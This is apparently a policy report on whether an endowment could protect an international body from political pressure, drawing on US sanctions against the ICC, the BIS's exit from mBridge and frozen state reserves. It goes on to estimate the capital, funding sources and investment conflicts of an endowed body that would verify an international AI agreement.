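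Supporters of local investment can argue that a public body should use its capital to help people as well as to earn income, but a social aim that is hard to measure gives managers an extra excuse for poor returns. Through S3i, UNOPS sought homes and renewable energy as well as a return, and got none of them. S3i also involved fraud, so its failure does not prove that every social investment will fail. A body could avoid giving managers this excuse by paying for social projects from its yearly budget, where their full cost is visible, and investing its capital only to earn income.

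A fiduciary duty helps managers resist political demands. The pension fund's representative can tell a government that its proposal would not serve members and pensioners. The Secretary-General is in a more awkward position because he also has to persuade governments to pay their UN dues. An endowed body would do better to give the duty to someone who does not raise money from the same governments.

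### The case for passive investment

Passive investment, in which a fund tracks a market index, leaves managers with few decisions that a government or businessman could influence. Nobody could have placed $58.8 million with Kendrick's private companies through a fund that tracked a public share index. Passive funds also charge low fees, and their results are easy to check because they should closely match the index. The IMF invests most of its endowment passively to avoid trading on inside information.

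Active managers may earn more than passive ones, particularly in markets where reliable information is scarce. Over fifteen years the pension fund beat its target with a portfolio that included private equity, real estate and infrastructure. But it has a large professional staff and thousands of members who have reason to complain if it invests badly. A small endowed body would have neither, so it would probably lose more through bad or corrupt choices than it could gain through good ones.

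Passive investment still leaves some political choices. Someone has to choose the index, decide how much to put into shares and bonds, and vote at company meetings or tell the fund manager how to vote. The body may also face criticism for owning companies it would never have picked. American companies make up more than half of the usual global share indexes by value, so a body that tracked one to stay neutral would still have most of its share portfolio in one country.

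## How states press bodies whose budgets they do not control

The United States has never paid dues to the International Criminal Court (ICC), but in October 2026 it put the whole court on its sanctions list, and the court may have no bank by April 2027. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) covers its own costs, yet in 2024 it left a payments project with China amid reports of political concern. Both bodies depended on banks, access to the dollar and member governments that had their own relations with the United States to consider, even though neither depended on annual US appropriations.

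### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC's 125 member states fund the court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The United States is not a member, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, so American soldiers serving in a member state could face charges. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) explains the American objection as an appeal to the old principle that no state has to submit to an international tribunal without its consent. The Trump administration also objects to the court's investigation of American conduct in Afghanistan and to its 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister.

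President Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 that allowed sanctions on people who work for the International Criminal Court or help it. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, then added to its sanctions list in stages.

| Date | Target | End of the period for winding down dealings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor | |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges | 8 July 2025 |
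| 20 August 2025 | Judges and deputy prosecutors | 19 September 2025 |
| 4 September 2025 | Palestinian human rights groups, including Al-Haq | |
| 18 December 2025 | More judges | 17 January 2026 |
| 18 August 2026 | Officials including Tomoko Akane, the court's president | |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself | 7 April 2027 |

OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) gave Americans about a month to end their dealings with the judges sanctioned in June. Any payment to a judge had to go into a blocked account in the United States, where the judge would own the money but could not use it.

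The October 2026 sanctions freeze any assets the court has in the United States and forbid Americans to provide it with money, goods or services. The Treasury also issued four licences, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One lets the court keep operating for 180 days, and the others exempt information technology services, the staff pension plan and activities related to detainees.

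The State Department said that the 180 days would give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns about the International Criminal Court (ICC). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was blunter: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The United States had similarly attached conditions to its UN dues, but it had no ICC dues to withhold, so it used its control over American companies and the dollar instead.

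### The effects on banking, software and staff

ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, handles the court's money. Its clearing division, which settles share trades, does a lot of business in the United States and made a net profit of €298 million in 2025. That business exposes the bank to American pressure, although it has no obvious reason to fear American law when it moves euros between accounts in the Netherlands. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*, cites Dutch reports that Washington could fine the bank, prosecute it or add it to the sanctions list. The court's account is almost certainly worth far less to ABN Amro than its American business.

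The US government may not need to do any of this. Cedric Ryngaert, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, said the rules were so unclear that companies could not tell whether they were covered. A cautious bank may then close an account it could legally have kept. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that technology companies and insurers face the same risk as banks.

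Software was an early weakness for the court. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with OpenDesk, a German open-source package. The October 2026 licence for information technology makes an immediate shutdown less likely, but the Treasury can withdraw it.

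The International Criminal Court has repeatedly protected its staff by paying them early. In January 2025 it paid salaries three months in advance, according to *International Criminal Court Prepares for Possible US Sanctions* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Algemeiner. That September it paid staff for the rest of the year and looked for other banking and software suppliers, according to Dawn's *US weighs sanctions against entire ICC; staff paid in advance as precaution* (2025). Once wages are in employees' own accounts, a freeze on the court's account cannot stop them. But each advance covers only a few months, and the court needs enough cash to pay a whole quarter's wages at once.

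In September 2026 Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, said the court had "buffered" itself against US sanctions, according to The News International's *ICC ‘buffered’ itself against US sanctions, deputy prosecutor says* (2026). Ten weeks later Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) warned that the court might soon be unable to receive members' contributions or pay its staff and suppliers. Amnesty was campaigning for European action and so had reason to stress the danger, but the Dutch government was also looking for a way to keep payments going. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called this "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

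Some of the damage came before the deadline. A partner organisation withdrew from a project to provide medical care to victims, delaying it by more than a year (Associated Press, *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*, ABC News, 2026). The member states moved their 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions on International Criminal Court officials and visa restrictions on some delegates (Assembly of States Parties, 2026).

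### Europe's options and pressure on member states

The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. The EU could add Trump's executive order to that list. ABN Amro would then break European law if it dropped the court as a client because of the sanctions, and risk American penalties if it didn't. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) argues for using the statute but concedes that member states have rarely applied it and interpret it differently. The United States sanctioned Al-Haq less than five months after the paper came out.

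Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that Berendsen has called the statute the "nuclear option". *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described it as a last resort in November, and that the European Commission had set no date for using it. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the Commission to act before the 180-day licence expires. If it did, companies would at least know their legal position, but many might still fear the US more than the EU.

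Amnesty proposes that the court open an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows accounts for international organisations. This is the more promising idea because a central bank has no commercial business in the United States to lose. The ordinary banks used by the court's employees, landlords and suppliers would still need to accept its payments. Amnesty suggests using publicly owned European banks with few American connections for some of these payments.

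The United States has also put pressure on the court through its members. Seven countries announced their withdrawal in the year to November 2026, and Chad cited the United States. Diplomats have circulated talking points among the remaining members that include narrowing the court's jurisdiction and ending its power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Eight governments, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, publicly opposed the sanctions, and the bureau of the Assembly of States Parties called for them to be lifted immediately. Three judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

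Akane has said that the court will continue its work independently. But if member states narrow its jurisdiction, the United States will have obtained much of what it wanted from a body it never funded. Russia, also a non-member, has issued arrest warrants for court officials (Human Rights Watch, 2025), but it has no comparable power over European banks.

An endowment would not have protected the ICC from these measures, and it could have exposed more of the court's money to them. A body funded by yearly dues seldom holds much more than a year's spending. An endowed body with a 4% yearly payout has 25 years' spending invested, and a hostile state with power over the custodian can block all of it.

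### The Bank for International Settlements and mBridge

The BIS, in Basel, belongs to 63 central banks and acts as a bank for them. Central banks deposit part of their reserves with it, and it invests the money mostly in safe, short-term assets that earn slightly more than it pays the depositors. A margin of a tenth of a percentage point on $300 billion of deposits would bring in $300 million a year. The BIS also earns returns on its own capital and charges for services such as asset management. This income pays for its staff and research, with enough left over to pay its owners a dividend.

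No parliament votes on the budget of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), but the bank needs depositors, who can take their money elsewhere, and access to the markets where it invests. The heads of six central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, sit on its board by right. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings and said it would not help anyone evade sanctions.

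In 2021 the BIS began work on mBridge with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in June 2024. A payment between two countries usually passes through a chain of commercial banks and is often in dollars, which gives the United States a chance to block it. On mBridge, banks can pay each other directly in digital currencies issued by their central banks. This is meant to be faster and cheaper, but it would also let countries make payments the United States could not stop.

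On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, then general manager of the BIS, announced that the bank was leaving mBridge. He said that after four years the partners could continue on their own, that the project had not failed, and that the decision was not political. He also denied that mBridge was designed for the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China.

Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that the BIS was considering ending the project after President Vladimir Putin promoted an alternative payments system at a BRICS summit in Kazan. Officials feared, Bloomberg reported, that the technology could help countries evade sanctions.

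Carstens's explanation is plausible because the BIS develops experimental systems and does not normally run them. The BIS also kept working on Agorá, a newer payments project whose partners include the Federal Reserve Bank of New York but not China's central bank. This fits his explanation, since Agorá was at a much earlier stage, but it also fits the political one. The announcement came a week after the Kazan summit, so politics probably played a part, but nobody has published evidence that a government ordered the BIS to leave.

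If political concern did contribute to the BIS's withdrawal from mBridge, the pressure was not on its budget, since the BIS could have afforded to stay. It had more to fear from losing the trust of the central banks that own it, deposit money with it and give it access to dollar markets. The other partners have continued the project without it.

### Frozen reserves in New York and Brussels

The two largest recent examples of frozen public money are the reserves of Afghanistan and Russia. In both cases, where the money was held largely determined which governments could block it. This makes them useful evidence about custody, even though the law protects state assets differently from the property of international organisations.

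When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the US government refused to give the Taliban access to it. In 2022 President Biden set aside half for the benefit of the Afghan people. That half went to a foundation in Geneva, which deposited it with the Bank for International Settlements. By 2025 the foundation had about $4 billion, including interest, but had spent none of it on aid or support for the Afghan economy. The other half stayed in New York while families of victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks sued for it. A federal judge ruled against them in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025. At the start of 2026, the Taliban had obtained neither half.

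The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. About €190 billion was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, and only around $5 billion was in the United States. Russia had reduced its dollar holdings after earlier American sanctions and moved much of the money into euros. The move would have helped if the United States had acted alone, but Europe joined the freeze. Russia kept control of the gold in its own vaults.

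Because Euroclear is based in Belgium, the Belgian government had an unusually strong say in what happened to the money. In 2025 the European Commission proposed using Russia's frozen reserves to finance a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium objected because it feared having to compensate Russia if the plan later failed in court. That December EU leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine. They had also replaced a freeze that needed unanimous renewal every six months with one with no fixed end. The reserves still belonged to Russia at the start of 2026.

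Russia also lost the use of the income. Euroclear earned about €6.9 billion in 2024 by investing cash from sanctioned Russian assets, and the EU directed most of the profit to Ukraine. An endowed body whose assets were frozen might have to close for lack of income, even if it eventually recovered all its principal.

### What legal immunity protects

International organisations have some protection that central banks lack. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN's property immunity from legal process "wherever located and by whomsoever held". It also forbids governments to confiscate that property or interfere with it by executive, judicial or legislative action. The UN may hold any currency and move its money freely between countries. A similar 1947 convention covers specialised agencies such as the WHO.

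Other bodies rely on their founding treaties, separate immunity agreements or headquarters agreements with their host countries. The BIS is especially well protected because its 1930 charter shields its assets and the deposits it holds from seizure in peace and war. That protection probably helped make it an acceptable place to keep the disputed Afghan money.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The International Criminal Court has its own agreement on privileges and immunities, but the United States is not a party, so it gives the court little protection against American sanctions. The United States has not joined the 1947 convention on the privileges and immunities of the UN's specialized agencies either. A headquarters agreement binds only the host state, so if a body based in Geneva keeps its shares with a custodian in New York, its agreement with Switzerland does not bind the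 US government.

National law can also narrow an international body's legal protection. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 covers organisations that the president designates, and the president can limit or withdraw their privileges. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court decided that the act gives organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. A court might treat some of an endowment's investment activity as commercial. Organisations with broader immunity under a treaty are less exposed to this ruling.

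Immunity also does not require private companies to do business with an international body. It may prevent a government from taking the ICC's money out of ABN Amro, but the bank does not have to keep the account open because of it. A body's immunity does not reliably protect its officials' personal bank cards and email accounts in countries that have sanctioned those officials.

### Research on funding and autonomy

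Researchers studying whether money makes international secretariats independent have mostly compared types of government contribution. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), Erin Graham traced the history of the UN's funding rules and found that voluntary contributions for named purposes let individual donors choose which programmes went ahead, which moved decisions away from the bodies in which all members vote. Her findings support giving an organisation money it can spend freely, but they come from the UN and concern donors' control over programmes, not sanctions or pressure from non-members.

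Michael Bauer and Jörn Ege's *Bureaucratic Autonomy of International Organizations' Secretariats* (2016) proposes a way to measure how autonomous secretariats are. It distinguishes a secretariat's ability to form its own views from its ability to act on them, and compares organisations on features such as formal powers, staffing and resources. A secretariat could score well on money but badly on legal powers. The measure is useful for comparing organisations on paper, but because independent income counts towards the autonomy score, a high score for a self-financing body cannot prove that its income made it independent in practice.

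For *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall assembled data on the performance of more than fifty international organisations, partly from evaluations by donor governments, and compared bodies that work on food. Organisations performed better when states had less control over their policies. This freedom came from alliances with groups such as NGOs and other international bodies, and from work so technical that governments found it hard to supervise, rather than from formal rules.

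An endowment is part of an organisation's formal design, so Lall's findings are a reason not to expect too much from one. They also suggest that the ICC's best defence may be support from the governments, lawyers and campaign groups that want it to survive. His evidence is limited because donor governments may rate organisations highly because they already like them, and data from a single period cannot easily show whether autonomy improves performance or good performance leads to autonomy.

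The IMF provides a more direct test because lending income paid for most of its work when researchers studied it. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, used data on about 190 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that countries were more likely to receive IMF programmes while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, even after allowing for their economic and political circumstances. The most likely explanation is that the IMF's major shareholders wanted those countries' votes on the Council, though the study cannot show what happened in any particular loan. If that explanation is right, governments used their voting power in the IMF to influence a body that financed itself, just as the United States could block the sale of the IMF's gold.

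Very few international bodies rely on endowments, too few for a large comparison with similar bodies funded by dues. The available research suggests that flexible income helps an organisation resist its donors, but that states with votes, legal power or control over markets can still influence it.

### Protections and their costs

A body can spread its investments among custodians in several countries. Suppose it splits a $2.5 billion endowment equally among four custodians, and one government freezes the share held in its country. The body still has $1.875 billion, whereas it would have nothing to spend if that custodian had held everything. With a 4% real return, the whole endowment could pay $100 million a year indefinitely. The remaining $1.875 billion could pay the same amount for about 35 years, or $75 million a year indefinitely.

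Each custodian charges fees and needs its own contracts, checks and audits, and splitting the fund may also lose it discounts for size. An extra cost of 0.05% a year would take $1.25 million annually from a $2.5 billion fund. The custodians' countries also have to be politically independent of one another. Four custodians in allied countries might all be told to freeze the fund, as happened with Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

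A state may also be able to reach assets whose custodian is in another country. A Swiss bank that holds American shares for a client normally does so through a chain of intermediaries that ends at a depository in New York. If half of the $2.5 billion is in a global share index and American companies make up 60% of that index, the United States could reach $750 million even if every custodian were elsewhere. Avoiding American shares would reduce this exposure, but it would also exclude much of the world market and could considerably reduce returns.

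Using several currencies protects payments as well as capital. Many dollar payments between foreigners pass through US banks, so sanctions can stop them. A body that pays its staff in euros or Swiss francs should hold enough of those currencies to cover its ordinary costs, which also reduces its exchange-rate risk. Holding more than it needs can be expensive. If the body moves $500 million into a currency whose bonds return one percentage point less, it gives up $5 million a year.

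Treaty immunity costs little but takes a lot of negotiation. The body needs it in every country where it keeps assets, not only at its headquarters, and each government has to give it effect in its own law. The founders have the most bargaining power before they choose the host and the custodians. Broad immunity makes it harder for employees, suppliers and injured people to sue, so the body needs a fair alternative such as arbitration. Suppliers may charge more if they doubt they could recover a debt.

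Finally, the body can keep a reserve in its host country, preferably at the central bank. A body that spends $100 million a year would need $200 million to cover two years. If this cash earns 1% after inflation instead of 4%, the body forgoes $6 million a year in returns, or 6% of its budget. The reserve gives it time to find new banks, go to court or negotiate. The ICC's advance payment of salaries served the same purpose on a smaller scale.

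Keeping a reserve in the host state gives the host more influence. Hosts already have influence over institutes of the United Nations University that depend on their grants and premises. The host may also have to weigh the body's safety against its own relations with a stronger state. The Dutch government, the largest shareholder in ABN Amro, has condemned the sanctions on the ICC, but Prime Minister Rob Jetten has also stressed the importance of dialogue with Washington.

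## What an endowed AI verification body would need

An AI verification body that spent $300 million a year would need about $7.5 billion of capital at a 4% real return, or $15 billion if its costs grew by 2% a year above inflation. The smaller sum is three-quarters of the IMF's endowment and about 19 times the Crop Trust's. The main published plans for international AI bodies rely on dues, gifts, fees or investors, and none includes an endowment.

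### The body's work and the plans to pay for it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed plans, a draft treaty that would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

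A technical body would check that states and companies followed the rules. It would track new chips from the factory, check what chips in monitored facilities were being used for, and police restricted research. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing before any run that needed approval could start. National intelligence and police agencies would do much of the searching for hidden chips, presumably at their own governments' expense.

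Members of an Executive Council would pay the technical body's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale they set themselves. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China. It would adopt the budget by consensus, so either government could leave the inspectors without money by refusing to agree to a budget, even if it was up to date on its dues.

In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is a forum for cooperation on civilian AI and not an inspectorate. Its members will pay yearly dues based on their contribution classes at the Universal Postal Union (Magliveras 2026). It may also earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, provided its council approves them and they do not distort its purposes.

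Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that states buy equity in a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes. Unlike an endowment, the project would spend this capital on developing AI and give investors a return. If an inspectorate used the same voting rule, the United States, the most important state it would inspect, could decide most questions alone.

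OpenAI said in May 2026 that it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, named the IAEA as one model for a US-led forum, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The IAEA relies on yearly dues, which makes it a poor model for funding such a body.

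In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) wanted the body to be able to do its core work even if it lost all voluntary contributions, and suggested that it also charge AI companies for audits. About 45 companies paying $200,000 each would bring in $9 million a year, or 3% of a $300 million budget.

### Estimating the yearly budget

Besides the IAEA, three organisations do parts of the work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. The CTBTO, which is preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, has over 300 staff and is building a global monitoring system. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models.

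| Organisation | Budget | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026–27 | £60 million | 80 |
| OPCW, all work, 2026 | €82.9 million | 95 |
| CTBTO, all work, 2026 | $139.3 million | 139 |
| IAEA nuclear verification, regular budget, 2026 | €171.4 million | 197 |
| IAEA nuclear verification, including unfunded needs, 2026 | €223.7 million | 257 |

The conversions assume $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound. The figures come from the OPCW (2025), the CTBTO's *The Organization*, the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and the British technology department, DSIT (2025). The IAEA's higher figure includes equipment and activities that its regular budget doesn't cover, so it has to find donors for them.

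A body that both inspected sites and tested models might cost about $337 million, as much as the IAEA's full verification needs and the British institute combined. A smaller inspectorate like the OPCW would cost under $100 million. Curl compared the budgets of 20 international bodies and put the cost of enforcing AI standards at $50–500 million a year. A range of $100–500 million seems reasonable, with $300 million in the middle.

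The cost would depend above all on how long inspectors stayed at each site. The OPCW plans 210 chemical industry inspections in 2026. If it spent its whole verification budget of €33.2 million on them, each would cost about $182,000, excluding headquarters costs. At that price, $300 million a year would pay for roughly 1,600 inspections.

Permanent supervision is far more expensive. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness, so a site with an American and a Chinese inspector always present would need ten. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year, including travel and support, the $300 million would pay for 150 sites and leave nothing for laboratories, chip tracking or management.

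Inspectors may have to stay for long periods at first because better tools are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many ideal technical methods do not yet work, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. The body would then be paying inspectors for work it hoped devices on the chips would eventually do.

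### The capital behind the budget

| Yearly budget | Costs rise with inflation | Costs rise 1% faster | Costs rise 2% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $5 billion |
| $300 million | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| $500 million | $12.5 billion | $16.7 billion | $25 billion |

These sums use the formulas for a permanent fund and assume a 4% real return, which is possible but far from certain. The UN pension fund earned 4.2% over fifteen years, while the Crop Trust earned about 2% over ten. If costs stay constant, a $300 million budget would need an endowment of $10 billion at a 3% return, or $15 billion at 2%.

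If founders raised only $5 billion and the body still spent $300 million a year, the money would last about 28 years at a 4% return, or about 21 years if costs also grew by 2% a year above inflation. That could be long enough for an agreement expected to last perhaps decades, and governments might prefer it to paying 50% more for a permanent fund.

The founders should also count the cost of benefits promised to staff after they retire. The IAEA pays for its retired officials' health insurance out of each year's budget and has set nothing aside for the future cost, which it estimated at €409 million at the end of 2023, close to a full year's operating budget. A new body would start with no retirees, but a similar promise could eventually leave it with a debt of around $280 million, which the calculations above do not include.

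### Why costs could grow faster than inflation

Staff costs make up 74% of the IAEA's operating budget. If an AI verification body had the same share and its salaries rose by 3% a year above inflation, its total costs would at first grow by 2.2% a year above inflation, even if its other costs rose no faster than inflation. It would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand chips and model training. It could pay less than the companies and appeal to recruits' sense of public duty, but if its pay fell too far behind, it would lose its best staff to the companies they had inspected.

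Computing could have a similar effect. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, spends about $30 million a year on computing, according to Curl. Suppose a verification body started with the same sum and its computing bill grew by 15% a year above inflation. After ten years the bill would be $121 million, and the $91 million increase alone would raise a $300 million budget by 30%. This growth rate may be too high, because testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one and the price of computing tends to fall. But the models will keep changing, and the body will have to keep updating its equipment to test them.

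The amount of work may grow too. Scher and colleagues note that developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation. To keep covering models at the same level of danger, the body might have to lower its thresholds and monitor more training runs. Nuclear inspections also began small. The IAEA's rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors in the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues for an AI counterpart to the agency.

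The AI Security Institute's budget shows how quickly a flat plan can become outdated. In October 2025 DSIT planned £60 million a year for four years, enough to maintain the institute's existing operations. Less than a year later, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government announced another £120 million, half of the original four-year total. A finance ministry can make such an increase in one budget, but an endowment would need another $3 billion to add $120 million a year.

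Costs might also fall. If engineers develop reliable tamper-resistant devices that report how chips are used, the body would need fewer inspectors, and AI could take over some of their analysis. An endowment sized for 2% cost growth would then have money to spare. Founders unwilling to pay $15 billion on a guess could begin with $7.5 billion and agree in advance when to review costs, but the review would reopen the question of who pays.

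### Sources of capital

#### Founding payments by states

On the OPCW's scale, the United States would pay 22% of the $7.5 billion capital, or $1.65 billion, and China would pay 20.2%, or about $1.5 billion. The American share is less than the United States owed to the UN's regular budget in April 2026. Under the draft treaty, only these two governments would pay at first, and an equal split would cost each of them $3.75 billion.

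A draft funding plan from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, sets separate minimums for annual, multi-year and one-time contributions from members of a new advisory centre. An AI verification body could offer states the same choice and put only the one-time payments into its endowment. Smaller states might prefer a single payment to avoid asking their parliaments for money every year, but a government that wanted the leverage of being able to withhold money later would choose annual dues.

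Founding payments would give large states a lot of influence over the agreement before they signed it. Curl suggests separating contributions from votes, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, does by giving each member one vote however much it pays. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept equal votes in a body that inspects their most valuable industry. They might accept a rule that capital buys no votes beyond those the treaty gives them for other reasons.

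Governments could also spread the cost by borrowing. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, a report by the Secretary-General on helping poorer countries use AI proposes "AI development bonds", which would raise money immediately against donors' later pledges. Similar bonds could fill an endowment before every government had paid. States might also be less willing to break their pledges if that meant failing to pay investors rather than falling behind on payments to an inspectorate.

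#### A levy on chips or computing

In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost $500,000, or about $31,000 each, so a 1% levy would add roughly $310 to the price of a chip. Raising a $7.5 billion endowment this way would require the sale of 24 million such chips. Curl noted in 2024 that technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new AI data centres. A 1% levy on $300 billion of that spending a year would raise the full endowment in two and a half years.

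Most governments never introduced the AU's import levy. A chip levy would need fewer governments to take part, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands control other essential parts of the supply chain. However, any of these four governments could delay or stop the collection, and Taiwan's political status would complicate any treaty that relied on its tax office.

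A temporary levy that builds up capital is safer than a permanent one that funds the yearly budget, because a body that depended on chip sales would lose income whenever it persuaded states to buy fewer chips. There is some precedent for charging an industry for international regulation. The ITU, the UN agency that coordinates satellites and radio frequencies, expected to get nearly 21% of its 2024 funding from charges such as satellite filing fees. But companies pay these fees for a service, while an AI company would be paying for an inspection it might not want.

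#### Gifts from companies

AI companies could afford to contribute. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a British laboratory that will apply AI to biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A verification body should accept only cash, because its endowment could not invest credits and because relying on them would mean using a company's own product to check that company.

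A cash gift of $100 million would produce $4 million a year, just over 1% of the budget. The company could not take the money back, but the body might hope for another gift. Curl describes safeguards proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, including a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on any one donor's share and a list of acceptable conditions. A 5% cap on the share of capital from all AI companies combined would limit their gifts to $375 million. Even a small gift could hurt the body's reputation if it later cleared the donor of a violation.

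#### Donated shares

A founder or company might find it easier to give shares than cash. But if $1.5 billion of a $7.5 billion endowment were in shares of AI companies, and those shares fell by 40% after the inspectors reported a violation, the body would lose $600 million, or two years' spending. A company could increase this risk by requiring the body to keep the shares for several years.

The body could remove most of this risk by accepting only shares that it is allowed to sell immediately, and instructing an outside firm to sell them before inspections begin. Large holdings have to be sold slowly to avoid pushing down the price, so a donation announced as $1.5 billion could turn out to be worth considerably less.

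### Owning the companies it inspects

A fund that tracks a global share index holds companies mostly in proportion to their market value, and AI has made several companies extremely valuable. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC together made up roughly a fifth of the usual global indexes. An endowment that invested passively to avoid political choices would therefore have a large share of its money in the companies its staff inspected.

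Suppose a $7.5 billion endowment holds 60% in shares, with an expected return of 5% a year after inflation, and 40% in bonds, with an expected return of 2.5%. The expected return of the whole fund is 4%. If AI and chip companies make up 20% of the shares, the fund has $900 million invested in them. If their prices fell 30% after a report of a violation, the fund would lose $270 million, nearly a year's budget, and its permanent income would fall by about $11 million a year.

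That is only 3.6% of the body's income, so a rational director would probably still publish the report. The appearance of a conflict of interest could do more harm. A state accused of cheating could say that the inspectors had protected American companies because the body owned shares in them. If the body had ever owned such shares, it would find this hard to disprove.

The agreement could also reduce the value of the endowment. Scher and colleagues accept that halting the most advanced AI development would impose costs on industry and financial markets. If founders put capital into a global index before the agreement took effect, the resulting market losses would leave less money to enforce it.

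| Approach | Expected real return | Yearly cost on $7.5 billion | Capital needed for $300 million a year | Direct loss if AI shares fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index fund | 4% | None | $7.5 billion | $270 million |
| Exclude AI and chip companies | 3.88% | $9 million | $7.7 billion | None |
| Hold only bonds | 2.5% | $112.5 million | $12 billion | None |
| Blind management | 3.9% | $7.5 million | $7.7 billion | $270 million |

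The table assumes that AI and chip companies return one percentage point a year more than other shares. If share prices already reflect these companies' prospects correctly, the expected cost of not holding them could be close to zero. The actual cost in a single year could be much larger. If AI shares rose by 30% and the rest by 6%, the endowment would miss out on $216 million of gains, which its trustees would have to explain.

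The endowment would also need a definition of an AI company, because utilities that power data centres and banks that lend to chipmakers would lose money too if the industry shrank. A workable rule would use a public register to exclude companies that own monitored facilities or make the chips the body tracks. The body should not sell its holdings in a company because of a suspicion, since the sale could alert both the market and the company.

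An endowment held in bonds would own no shares, but it would need $4.5 billion more capital to fund the same budget. It would also create a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than shares would, because the United States government is the largest issuer of safe bonds and the body would inspect the United States.

Under blind management, an outside firm invests the money and does not tell the body which assets it has bought. The table includes an assumed 0.1% a year in extra fees for this secrecy. This would help prevent inspectors from trading on confidential findings, but any director would know that a large, diversified fund probably held Nvidia, and the body would still lose money when AI shares fell. Excluding the inspected companies from an otherwise passive fund costs about the same under these assumptions and removes the direct conflict.

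Even if the fund excluded AI companies, the body would still have a financial stake in its findings. If news of a major violation frightened investors enough to push all other shares down by 15%, the fund would lose $675 million.

### The case that an endowment ends the threat

Once a state has paid into an endowment, it has no further payments to withhold. It can complain to the director or leave the organisation, but the endowment still pays the staff.

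Funding that members can't withhold matters more for AI verification than for most international work because a violator could choose when to stop paying. A government planning an illegal training run could delay its dues a few months beforehand and blame its parliament or its accounting year. Inspectors would then have to cancel visits just when they were most needed. Curl expects almost any decision affecting the balance between the United States and China to upset one of them, so the body's ordinary work would regularly give its main contributors reasons to retaliate.

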